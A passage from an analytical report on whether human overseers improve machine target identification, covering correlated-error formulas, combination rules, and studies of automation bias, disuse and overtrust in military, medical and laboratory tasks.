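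The sensor and overseer in the 1,000-vehicle example are closer in quality, with d′ values of 2.56 and 1.68. If false calls were limited to 1% of non-targets, the sensor alone would find 59% of the targets. With the same limit, the ideal pair would find 77% if their evidence were independent, but only 63% if the correlation between their evidence were ρ = 0.4.

These sensitivities belong to one question at a time, so a pair needs a separate calculation for a vehicle's type and for its ownership.

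### How shared errors cancel the gain

The formula can be rearranged to show what the weaker member contributes:

d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the machine is the stronger member, d₁² is its contribution, and the rest is what the human adds. The human's addition is never negative, so an ideally weighted pair is at least as good as the machine alone. But this addition is zero when ρ equals d₂ ÷ d₁, the weaker sensitivity divided by the stronger, which is 0.5 in the example. The human's evidence is then no more informative than a noisy copy of the machine's, and the pair scores 84%, the same as the machine alone.

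| ρ | Human's ideal weight, if the machine's is 1 | Vehicles right, ideal weights | Vehicles right, weights that assume independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 86.8% | 80.9% |

Above ρ = 0.5, the human's evidence helps only if it has a negative weight. Suppose tarpaulins make some lorries look like armoured vehicles to both the human and the machine, and the human responds to little else. A strong impression from the human then mainly indicates a tarpaulin, so the pair should discount the machine's evidence. At ρ = 0.8, this correction helps as much as independent evidence would. But relying on it in practice would be reckless, because it requires a good estimate of ρ and counts the overseer's "target" against the vehicle being a target. Above ρ = 0.5, it is more sensible to leave the human's opinion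 out of that identification.

The last column shows a pair that ignores the correlation and weights its evidence as if it were independent. This pair does worse than the machine alone once ρ exceeds about 0.31. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and cite experiments in which people make it. In their mathematical model, the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With little overlap, even a person who neglects correlation benefits from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because the person counts the shared evidence twice, and only a much better AI makes up for that. With high overlap, assistance is never the best option. The human alone does best when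 the AI is weak, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough. They also find that, at every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better.

The gain fades gradually as correlation rises. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that it stops at a sharp threshold. In their example, two members who are each right 80% of the time cannot gain anything by combining their answers and confidence once their errors have a correlation of 0.8. This conflicts with the formula, which for two equal members becomes d′² = 2d² ÷ (1 + ρ) and so exceeds d² at every ρ below 1. Two members at 80% whose evidence has a correlation of 0.9 can still reach 80.6%. Guo and colleagues measure the correlation between wrong answers, not between evidence, but the correlation between wrong answers also reaches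 1 only when the evidence is identical. Their formula for the team's accuracy has a more basic fault, since it gives 75% to two members who both guess at random. The claimed threshold is therefore not a reason to rule out a team.

### Simpler rules for combining two judgements

Ideal weighting requires the human and the machine each to report how strong their evidence is, and someone to calculate the combined result. Overseers usually see only a label and decide by a simpler rule. Bartlett and McCarley compare several such rules with ideal weighting to give designers benchmarks for assessing real operators.

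One rule, "best decides", always follows the better member. "Yes/yes" is the "both" rule that the camera and radar used, and "no/no" is the "either" rule. Two other rules settle disagreements at random, like the overseer who sided with the sensor 60% of the time. The coin-flip rule gives each member an even chance, and probability matching follows the machine as often as the machine is right, which here is 84% of the time.

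Under the more refined contingent criterion rule, the machine gives its label first, and the human then becomes readier to say "target" after a "target" label and more reluctant after a "non-target" label. The ideal adjustment depends on how often the label is right. If p is the probability that the vehicle is a target given the label, the human should say "target" when their own evidence is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely for a target as for a non-target. After a "target" label in the example, p is 84%, so the human should overrule the machine only if their own evidence favours "non-target" by more than 5.3 to 1.

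The following scores assume independent errors and no bias in either member working alone.

| Rule | Pair's d′ | Vehicles right |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | 2.24 | 87% |
| Equal weighting | 2.12 | 86% |
| Contingent criterion, ideally adjusted | 2.06 | 85% |
| Best decides (here, always the machine) | 2.00 | 84% |
| Probability matching | 1.81 | 82% |
| Yes/yes or no/no | 1.86 | 77% |
| Coin flip | 1.45 | 77% |

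Only the first three rules beat the machine, and all three use the strength of the human's evidence. The contingent criterion rule gains less than a point, about a quarter of what ideal weighting gains, because the human receives only the machine's label. The gain can be larger if the machine also displays its confidence, that confidence is accurate, and the human uses it.

Yes/yes, no/no and the coin flip all score 77%, the average of the two members' scores, because none of them accounts for which member is more likely to be right. But yes/yes and no/no have a much higher d′ than the coin flip. Their errors come largely from being too strict or too lenient, which might suit a different mix of targets and non-targets.

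Because only 5% of the vehicles in the 1,000-vehicle example are targets, the overseer should confirm the sensor's "target" label only if the overseer's own evidence favours "target" by more than about 2 to 1.

Operators say "target" more readily after the aid gives a "target" label, but this does not show which rule they follow. Researchers have taken it as evidence for the contingent criterion rule. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any rule under which people tend to agree with the aid produces the same pattern, including flipping a coin whenever they and the aid disagree.

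### A human or a second machine?

A military that wants a second opinion on a machine's identification could ask a person or use another machine. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared these options on photographs of 16 everyday categories, such as cars, boats and bears. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. For each image, at least six of their 145 participants chose a category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on distorted pictures, classified the same images.

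Their statistical model assumes that the human and the machine each have an underlying score for every category, that the correct category scores higher on average, and that the human's and machine's scores are correlated. The machine's scores are available as probabilities, but the model has to infer the human's from the chosen category and the confidence rating. It estimates the correlation and the skill of both from images whose correct category is known, then combines their answers on new images.

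The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. Some images that nearly every participant got wrong were easy for most of the networks, and the reverse also happened. A human paired with a machine often beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, sometimes even when the human was less accurate than the machine. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity. Beating both kinds of pair is a harder test than beating the better member, because an ideally combined pair of machines does at least as well as either machine alone.

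The human and machine together beat the better of the two only within a fairly narrow range, where both were about equally accurate. The formula roughly estimates that range for identifying targets. Adding a second machine with a d′ of 2, whose evidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the first's, raises accuracy from 84% to 86%. A human whose correlation with the machine is 0.4 would have to be right about 78% of the time alone to add as much. The human in the example, who is right 69% of the time, would raise accuracy only to 84.3%.

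Confidence ratings also improved accuracy. At the lightest distortion, the model's combined answers were right 93.3% of the time when it used both members' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse, and 89.5% of the time when it used none of this information. At the heaviest distortion, the figures were 74.8% and 63.6%. The machine's confidence contributed most, but the human's helped too, even when rated on a three-point scale.

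A program combined the participants' answers with the networks' answers, which the participants never saw. The results therefore show what information the two sets of answers contained, but not how a person would use a machine's advice. Each photograph also had one correct label, whereas there is no single correct label for a man with a rifle.

### Combining judgements without knowing how errors overlap

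The model was trained to estimate how human and machine errors overlap, using images with known answers. A military that deploys a system in a new place may have no such data. It may know only that each member is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the vehicles a member rates as 70% likely to be targets are targets.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this is not enough. They considered every fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no, and called a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member. Every reliable rule follows the same member all the time, except where another member is completely certain. Any other rule for combining the two judgements will, in some situations, be less accurate than both members.

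A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. A human and a machine each estimate the probability that each of 64 vehicles is a target, and the pair calls a vehicle a target if the average of their two estimates is above 50%.

| Vehicles | True class | Machine's probability | Human's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Target | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | Target | 40% | 100% | 70% |
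| 3 | Non-target | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 27 | Target | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Target | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Non-target | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The human and the machine are both calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of being a target to 30 vehicles, of which 27 are targets, and 40% to the other 5, of which 2 are targets. No vehicle gets 40% from both. Each alone makes 5 errors. Averaging their probabilities gives 6 errors, because it labels all six non-targets as targets. Following the more confident member gives the same 6 errors.

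Yet someone with records of past cases could avoid every error here, because a vehicle is a non-target whenever one member gives 90% and the other 40%. The 90% is still accurate across all the vehicles that receive it. A good combination depends on how the members behave together, which calibration doesn't measure because it describes each member separately.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that most teams fail. It also doesn't contradict the formula for ideal weighting, which assumes known sensitivities, a known correlation and bell-shaped evidence. Peng and colleagues say that combination can succeed through independent errors or through learning from cases where both members' answers and the truth were recorded. They doubt that anyone can guarantee independence between a person and an algorithm, so they put more hope in learning.

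The exception for certainty suggests a cautious division of work, in which one member decides and the other only corrects obvious mistakes. For example, an overseer who has just spoken by radio to the crew of a friendly vehicle can safely reject a "target" label on it. The guarantee does not hold if the overseer is only 95% sure, or feels certain but is sometimes wrong.

Uncertainty about the machine causes a related difficulty. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how good their own judgement is but has only a rough idea of how well the AI's predictions track the truth. If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, any information the AI added would help. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of improving only if

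γ < δ × n

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's judgement that is error. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any guaranteed positive link between the AI and the truth is enough. If they tend to go the same way, the AI must be better or the person worse. A person whose judgement is 80% error can tolerate four times as much shared error as one whose judgement is 20% error. Byun and Wilder compare the result with the person alone, so meeting the condition guarantees augmentation but not synergy.

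They also measured the correlation between the errors of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and those of human forecasters. It was 0.96 on a collection of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason against the usual view lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34, but the second was the only case in 12 tests of such instructions where the correlation became negative. Because the correlation varies so much between tasks (it was 0.4 with photographs), a weapons developer can't rely on a typical value and has to measure ρ on the identification task itself, with the people who will do it.

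### Overriding the machine correctly

The pair's result can also be worked out by counting, without any assumption about bell curves. Suppose the pair keeps every answer on which its members agree. Its score then differs from the machine's only where the human overrides the machine:

pair's accuracy − machine's accuracy = share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a wrong override

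The pair beats the machine only if more than half of the human's overrides are correct. Likewise, it beats the human only if the machine is right in more than half of the cases where the human gives way to it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call these conditions human correction and algorithmic correction, and prove that together they are necessary and sufficient for synergy when the pair keeps the answers its members agree on. If the machine is more accurate than the human, human correction alone is enough.

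If the machine is right 84% of the time, the human is right 69% of the time, and they judge independently, they disagree about 37% of vehicles. The human is right in only 30% of those disagreements, so a human who always overrides the machine lowers the pair's accuracy to 69%. Under the ideal contingent criterion rule, the human overrides the machine on about 3% of vehicles and is right 60% of the time, which makes the pair slightly more accurate than the machine alone. To achieve this gain, the overseer has to accept the machine's judgment in most disagreements.

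Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, received the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The table gives the accuracy at each stage. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of overrides that were correct.

| Diagnosis | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were correct |
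|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding, video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis, video | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions, video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The final decision was more accurate than the clinician alone in all seven, but more accurate than both the clinician and the AI in only three. In those three, the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. Where the AI was better, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were correct.

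The gain was largest for spinal X-rays, even though clinicians sometimes changed their diagnosis after seeing that the AI agreed with it. They changed 16 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and 10 wrong ones to correct ones, but their correct overrides of the AI more than made up for this net loss of six. The spinal set was by far the smallest, with 288 decisions, so its nine-point gain is less certain than the three-point gain for colorectal lesions, which is based on more than 10,000 decisions.

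Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four sets a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts better fit disuse, which means giving too little weight to a better adviser. In the data on gut bleeding, the AI was right and the clinician wrong 1,025 times, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in only 376 of those cases. Clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 75 times. They would have scored 83% instead of 78% by always accepting the AI's answer.

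Part of the pattern also follows from relative accuracy alone. When the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so a person who usually sticks to their first answer will override it wrongly more often than correctly. When the person is more accurate, the same habit produces mostly correct overrides, which look like good judgement. Seven data sets, five of them with a simulated AI, cannot show whether a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Testing that would require giving similar clinicians AIs of different quality on the same cases.

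Counting overrides treats every error as equally serious. In the earlier veto example, 76 of the overseer's 85 vetoes were correct, but the other 9 let real targets go.

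## How well do people use an automated identification aid?

In Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians mostly kept a wrong diagnosis even when the AI offered the right one. Laboratory experiments can measure this tendency more exactly because the experimenter sets the aid's accuracy and knows the right answer for every image.

### Good aids, poorly used

Bartlett and McCarley tested their combination rules in three experiments with 113 adults recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether orange or blue dots were more common in an image. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the task was hard. Everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. Participants read the 93% figure in the instructions and saw after every image whether their answer was correct. An overseer in combat rarely gets either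 kind of information, so the experiment gave people an unusually good chance to learn how far to trust the aid.

Alone, participants had a hit rate of about 82% and a false alarm rate of about 14%, which means they got about 84% right if both colours were equally common. With the aid they got about 90% right, which was better than they did alone but worse than the aid's own 93%, so there was augmentation without synergy. A person with those unaided rates has a d′ of about 2, and ideal weighting of their judgements and the aid's would have raised accuracy to about 96%.

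Bartlett and McCarley also calculated, from each participant's unaided score, the d′ that each rule would have given. The pooled results of the three experiments were:

| Rule | Participants' d′, compared with the rule |
|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | 1.00 lower |
| Equal weighting | 0.92 lower |
| Contingent criterion, ideally adjusted | 0.69 lower |
| No/no | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | 0.29 lower |
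| Probability matching | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | 0.27 higher |

Participants came closest to the two least efficient rules, and the gap of 0.11 to probability matching is within the margin of error.

In two of the experiments the aid displayed the strength of its evidence as well as a colour, for instance "Orange 2.14". Given how the experimenters generated these ratings, 2.14 meant that the aid was almost certainly right, and 0.2 meant that it was right about 65% of the time. Participants knew only that a higher number was better, but they could have accepted the aid's answer when the number was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low. They seem to have ignored the number. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number and by 0.55 in the one without it. The experiment with the 0.58 gain also awarded points for correct answers, but the difference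 is too small to show that the points helped. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have been avoiding the effort of reading and remembering the number.

Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The shift in their criterion would have suited an aid that was right about 78% of the time. The data fit equally well with a second explanation, that each person gave way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, ranging from almost never to almost always across participants. The difference matters for synergy because a person who leans too little still overrides the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, and those overrides are the most likely to be correct. A person who gives way at random overrides the aid just as often when their evidence is weak. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because they find it unlikely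 that people share no common tendency, but they acknowledge that the data don't decide between the two.

The results were worse on more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray pictures of luggage for a knife, again with a 93% accurate aid. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain the target was, and how common knives were. Performance hardly changed across the experiments and stayed closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient rule tested.

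Matching faces is closer to the problem of identifying a particular person. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people matched faces with help from a facial recognition system. The people with the system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again near that of the least efficient rules. On these results, a military that added such an overseer to a facial recognition system would make more mistaken identifications.

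### Larger losses with better aids

A follow-up experiment tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's judgements, while the 60% aid did not. But people used the aids less efficiently as accuracy rose, and they came close to the best possible result only with the 60% aid.

This makes sense if people give every aid too little weight. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 correctly identifies 84% of vehicles alone. Giving an independent, 60% accurate aid its ideal weight would raise that to only 85%, so ignoring the aid loses one percentage point. The ideal is about 93% with an 85% accurate aid and about 98% with a 96% accurate aid, so ignoring those aids loses about 8 and 14 points.

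*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested the pattern with 127 participants, varying the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the aid. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. The study attributes this to people failing to rely more on an aid when it is better or when their own judgement is worse.

The finding about difficulty is a problem for targeting. A military has most to gain from an aid when the vehicle is far away, half hidden or seen through haze, and an overseer's unaided judgement is poor in those conditions. If the aid works by radar and keeps its accuracy, the overseer should defer to it much more than on a clear day, but the 127 participants did not make enough of that adjustment. In the earlier snow example, the overseer should defer less, because the sensor got worse and the person did not. An overseer therefore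 has to judge whether the conditions have impaired the aid or their own judgement, and the experiments suggest that people respond weakly even when only their own task gets harder.

### Aids for finding and identifying targets

In the dot and baggage experiments, the aid gave one answer per image, but soldiers may see many marks laid over a landscape. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues studied such a display in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), with partial funding from a US Army laboratory. Their 140 participants were students and online workers, not soldiers. Their task was to click on every tank in 54 computer-generated grassland scenes, while the display put a small tank icon over each object it identified as a tank.

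For one group, the display missed some tanks, leaving them without icons. For the other, it gave false alarms by putting tank icons on some houses. The display's reliability varied from 25% to 100%, and participants also searched some scenes without icons. Even at the lowest reliability, the group with misses did no worse than without the display, compensating by searching for longer. False alarms hurt performance even when they were fairly few. Although the display marked every tank correctly for the false-alarm group, these participants were more than four times as likely as the other group to miss a tank, and twice as likely to click on something that was not one. They also spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons grew, and Monfort and colleagues conclude that they gave up. All of these problems were worse at greater distances.

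The false-alarm group also had fewer tanks to find, because the designers made false alarms by replacing tanks with marked houses. At 25% reliability, that group had only 9 tanks and the other group had 36. The rarity of tanks may explain part of the gap between the groups. But rare targets are normal in the field, and they produce this kind of display, with many false alarms. In the false-alarm group, reliability was the share of icons that stood over real tanks, which is the positive predictive value. By that measure, the sensor in the 1,000-vehicle example, at 32%, would resemble the two worst displays in this experiment.

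The two groups reported similar levels of trust in the display, although one performed far worse. A developer who relied on users' opinions would have had little reason to prefer either display.

Another kind of aid identifies friends instead of enemies. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes a device that pairs a laser on the soldier's rifle with transponders on the helmets of friendly troops. The soldier points the laser at someone, and a reply from the transponder identifies that person as a friend. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

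The chance that someone who gives no reply is an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies present. Suppose a soldier meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, and one in ten of the friends' transponders is broken. The 19 people who give no reply are 10 enemies and 9 friends. If the soldier met 50 of each, 50 enemies and only 5 friends would give no reply. Treating silence as "enemy" is far more dangerous in the first case, even though the device works equally well in both.

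Bryant summarises experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on how people rely on such a device. They measured reliance by comparing each participant's criterion for shooting with the ideal one for the aid's accuracy. Participants found it hard to estimate that accuracy. Those who believed the aid was accurate tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. Trust also depended on things unrelated to accuracy, such as how the soldier activated the device and the form of its reply, though these generally did not affect reliance. When the experimenters told participants the true accuracy, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also knew their aid's accuracy but still gave the aid far too little weight, so telling people the accuracy does not guarantee that they will use an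 aid well.

### Following a bad aid

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people will follow an aid that has no information about the target. In a simulated drone mission, each participant saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

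In the first experiment, 135 participants met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers had been right 72% of the time, but their final answers on the trials where the robot disagreed were right only 54% of the time. The robot agreed on the other half of the trials, where people almost never changed their minds, so accuracy over the whole task fell to about 63%. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and reversed 67% of the identifications that the robot disagreed with. Accuracy on those trials fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Making the robot less human made little difference, as people still reversed 65% of these identifications when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

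People who reversed their answer had been less sure of it. In the first experiment, they had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. People were also more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a correct one, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the advice was worthless, but the participants couldn't know that. The robot said it was a partner programmed to process imagery and that it could make mistakes, and its answers were never checked against the truth. Participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. Someone who believes a partner is more able is right to give way in most disagreements. Their mistake was to believe it without evidence, and a soldier could do the same with a new system after an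 impressive demonstration. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not design the task to reproduce military target identification.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is likely to rely too much on AI, using a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended towards automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as more or less competent. In a military, a short introductory course could therefore move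 a recruit from distrusting the system to trusting it too much.

### Why people do both

Much of the apparent conflict between disuse and automation bias disappears once the aid's accuracy is taken into account. Participants deferred to the random robot in 58% and 67% of disagreements. In baggage screening, with an aid that was right 93% of the time, the best-fitting rule was that people deferred in half of disagreements. The rates are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but it is striking that people did not defer more to the much more accurate aid.

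Suppose an overseer who is right 80% of the time always sides with the aid in 60% of disagreements, as in the example at the start of the report:

| Aid's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Better member alone | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 62% | 80% (overseer) | 18 |
| 60% | 68% | 80% (overseer) | 12 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% (either) | 0 |
| 90% | 86% | 90% (aid) | 4 |
| 96% | 90% | 96% (aid) | 6 |

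The overseer behaves identically in the first and last rows, but a researcher who tested only the conditions in the first row would report overreliance, and one who tested only those in the last would report disuse.

What people know about the aid also differs between experiments. Someone who sees the aid make an obvious mistake may lose more trust in it than the mistake deserves. Holbrook's participants never saw such a mistake because nobody told them the right answers. People also rely less on the aid when they are confident in their own judgment. A person who has formed a firm impression of an image tends to keep it, but someone trying to remember which of eight images carried which symbol has only a weak impression. An overseer watching a vehicle on a clear video feed is more likely to have a firm impression than one approving a list of coordinates produced by software, who may follow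 the software almost blindly.

The same person can also make both errors in one session. Suppose an idealised participant with a d′ of 2 uses a 93% accurate aid whose errors are independent of their own, and shifts their criterion as far as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did on average. Out of 1,000 images, the aid is right on 930 and wrong on 70.

| Who decides | Errors where the aid is right | Errors where the aid is wrong | All errors |
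|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 148 | 11 | 159 |
| Person with the aid, typical shift | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Person with the aid, ideal shift | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Aid alone | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The real participants did a little worse than the result in the second row. On images the aid gets wrong, the person makes twice as many errors with it as without it, which looks like automation bias. But 54 of the 77 errors come from overruling the aid when it was right, which is disuse. The ideal user accepts the aid's mistakes even more often, 43 times out of 70, because the person's own evidence is usually too weak to justify an override.

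A count of the errors an overseer failed to catch cannot by itself show automation bias. An investigator who examines a strike on the wrong vehicle will see that the operator followed the aid, but not the occasions when following it prevented an error. To show a bias, the investigator would need to know how strong the contrary evidence was and how often the aid was right in similar cases.

### Two aids at once

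Overseers of several sensors have to judge more than one aid, and researchers have studied this much less. In a doctoral dissertation, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) simulated a search of an office building by unmanned ground vehicles. Participants looked for critical signs such as a terrorist, an unconscious civilian or a bomb, with recommendations from two aids. Depending on the condition, they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

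Participants could adjust their trust and reliance to how well each aid performed. But when one aid was better than the other, each aid's quality affected how reliable the other seemed and how much participants relied on it. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether the aids were people, similar robots or different robots. Participants were less willing to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same one.

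That kind of spillover would be harmful with the earlier pair of a camera and a thermal imager that misses many targets but rarely raises a false alarm. An overseer who has repeatedly watched the imager miss targets may start to doubt its alarms too. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the imager but not the camera labels 12 of the 1,000 vehicles as targets, and 3 of them are, or 26%. The camera but not the imager labels 112 as targets, and 18 of them are, or 16%. An overseer who treated the two sensors as equals would estimate a 5% chance that a vehicle in either group is a target, and one who preferred the camera because it finds more targets would send a drone to check the wrong group first.

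Ross's findings concern trust in each aid and do not settle what an overseer does when two aids give opposite labels to the same object. The experiments with one aid give some grounds for a prediction. In the earlier example, the camera and radar conflict on 180 vehicles, only 9 of which are targets. If an overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% judges each of these vehicles as if nothing were known about it, they will correctly identify about 7 targets and mistake about 34 other vehicles for targets. Only 17% of their "target" calls will be right.

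To do better, the overseer must confirm a target only when their own evidence favours "target" by more than 19 to 1. They would then confirm about 2 of the 9 targets and make about one false call. People rarely become that strict. Bartlett and McCarley link their results to "sluggish beta", a wider pattern in which people adjust their criterion too little when targets become rare or errors become more serious. An overseer who settles disputes between sensors is therefore likely to approve too many targets, even if they favour neither sensor.

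Agreement between aids, by contrast, may make people overconfident. When the robot in Holbrook's experiment agreed with a participant, the participant's confidence rose by an average of 16 points out of 100, although the agreement was random and so carried no information. An overseer who sees two matching labels will probably become more confident even if the second is partly or wholly copied from the first. These experiments give no evidence that people give agreement less weight when aids share errors without being told about those errors.

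### From volunteers to trained operators

Nearly all of these participants were students, online workers or members of the public, who spent less than an hour on a task they had never done before. The exact numbers should not be applied to a trained air-defence crew, which knows its equipment, may learn when it fails, and has stronger reasons to try hard.

Some evidence suggests that training does not remove the problem. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data gave too little weight to a more accurate AI even though they were working in their own profession. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose case studies include US Army and Navy air-defence incidents, that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. People also adjust too little across dots, luggage and faces, and the problem was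 worse with luggage than with dots, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one set of images.

Greater motivation may help soldiers less than one would hope. Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers would be more motivated than their volunteers, but point out that combat often means long periods of watching with little contact, in which anyone's attention eventually fails. They expect soldiers to cope with a display full of false alarms for a while, but with growing mental strain.

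Field conditions also add influences that the laboratory leaves out, such as briefings. A briefing can make an overseer more willing to call a target hostile before the aid has displayed anything. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village without an aid and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When the instructions before a patrol mentioned a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts. They were not significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies slightly more often.

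The Canadian project also planned to test its models in the field but had to give up. Organisers of military exercises did not want to change their training plans to suit an experiment. The most promising exercise, at an air force base in Florida in July 2008, offered no way to measure how well people identified targets, and the forward air controllers, who make many of the key decisions, were helping to run it instead of taking part.

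## Have human–machine teams beaten both of their members in experiments?

A few experiments on dots, luggage and faces can't show how human–machine teams perform in general, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered every comparable experiment they could find. Their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. On average, the teams did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two members.

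The researchers searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI system did a task together. It also had to report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. Seventy-four papers qualified, describing 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways.

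An effect size puts results from different tasks on a single scale. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

They also applied a slight correction for small samples. The baseline is the better member for synergy and the human alone for augmentation. Suppose many overseers examine the 1,000 vehicles, averaging 80% alone and 86% with the sensor. If the sensor alone gets 90% and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is +0.6 for augmentation and −0.4 for synergy.

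Across all 370 effect sizes, teams on average did worse than their better member (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the human alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score about two points below the better member and about six points above people working alone. By convention, the loss is small and the gain is medium to large.

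The loss does not depend on any one study, since it stayed between −0.19 and −0.28 when single results, experiments or papers were left out. The gain of +0.64 is less certain because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the team beats the human alone, which would exaggerate it. They found no such sign for synergy.

Results also vary widely around the average. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the spread in the synergy results, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. Of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the team was more accurate than both of its members. Some of those results are probably due to chance, but teams that beat both members are not rare in the laboratory.

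### Where teams gained and where they lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then compared groups of experiments, taking one feature at a time.

| Group of results | Effect sizes | Team against the better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Answer is one of two options | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
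| Answer is one of several categories | 180 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| Task uses images | 164 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
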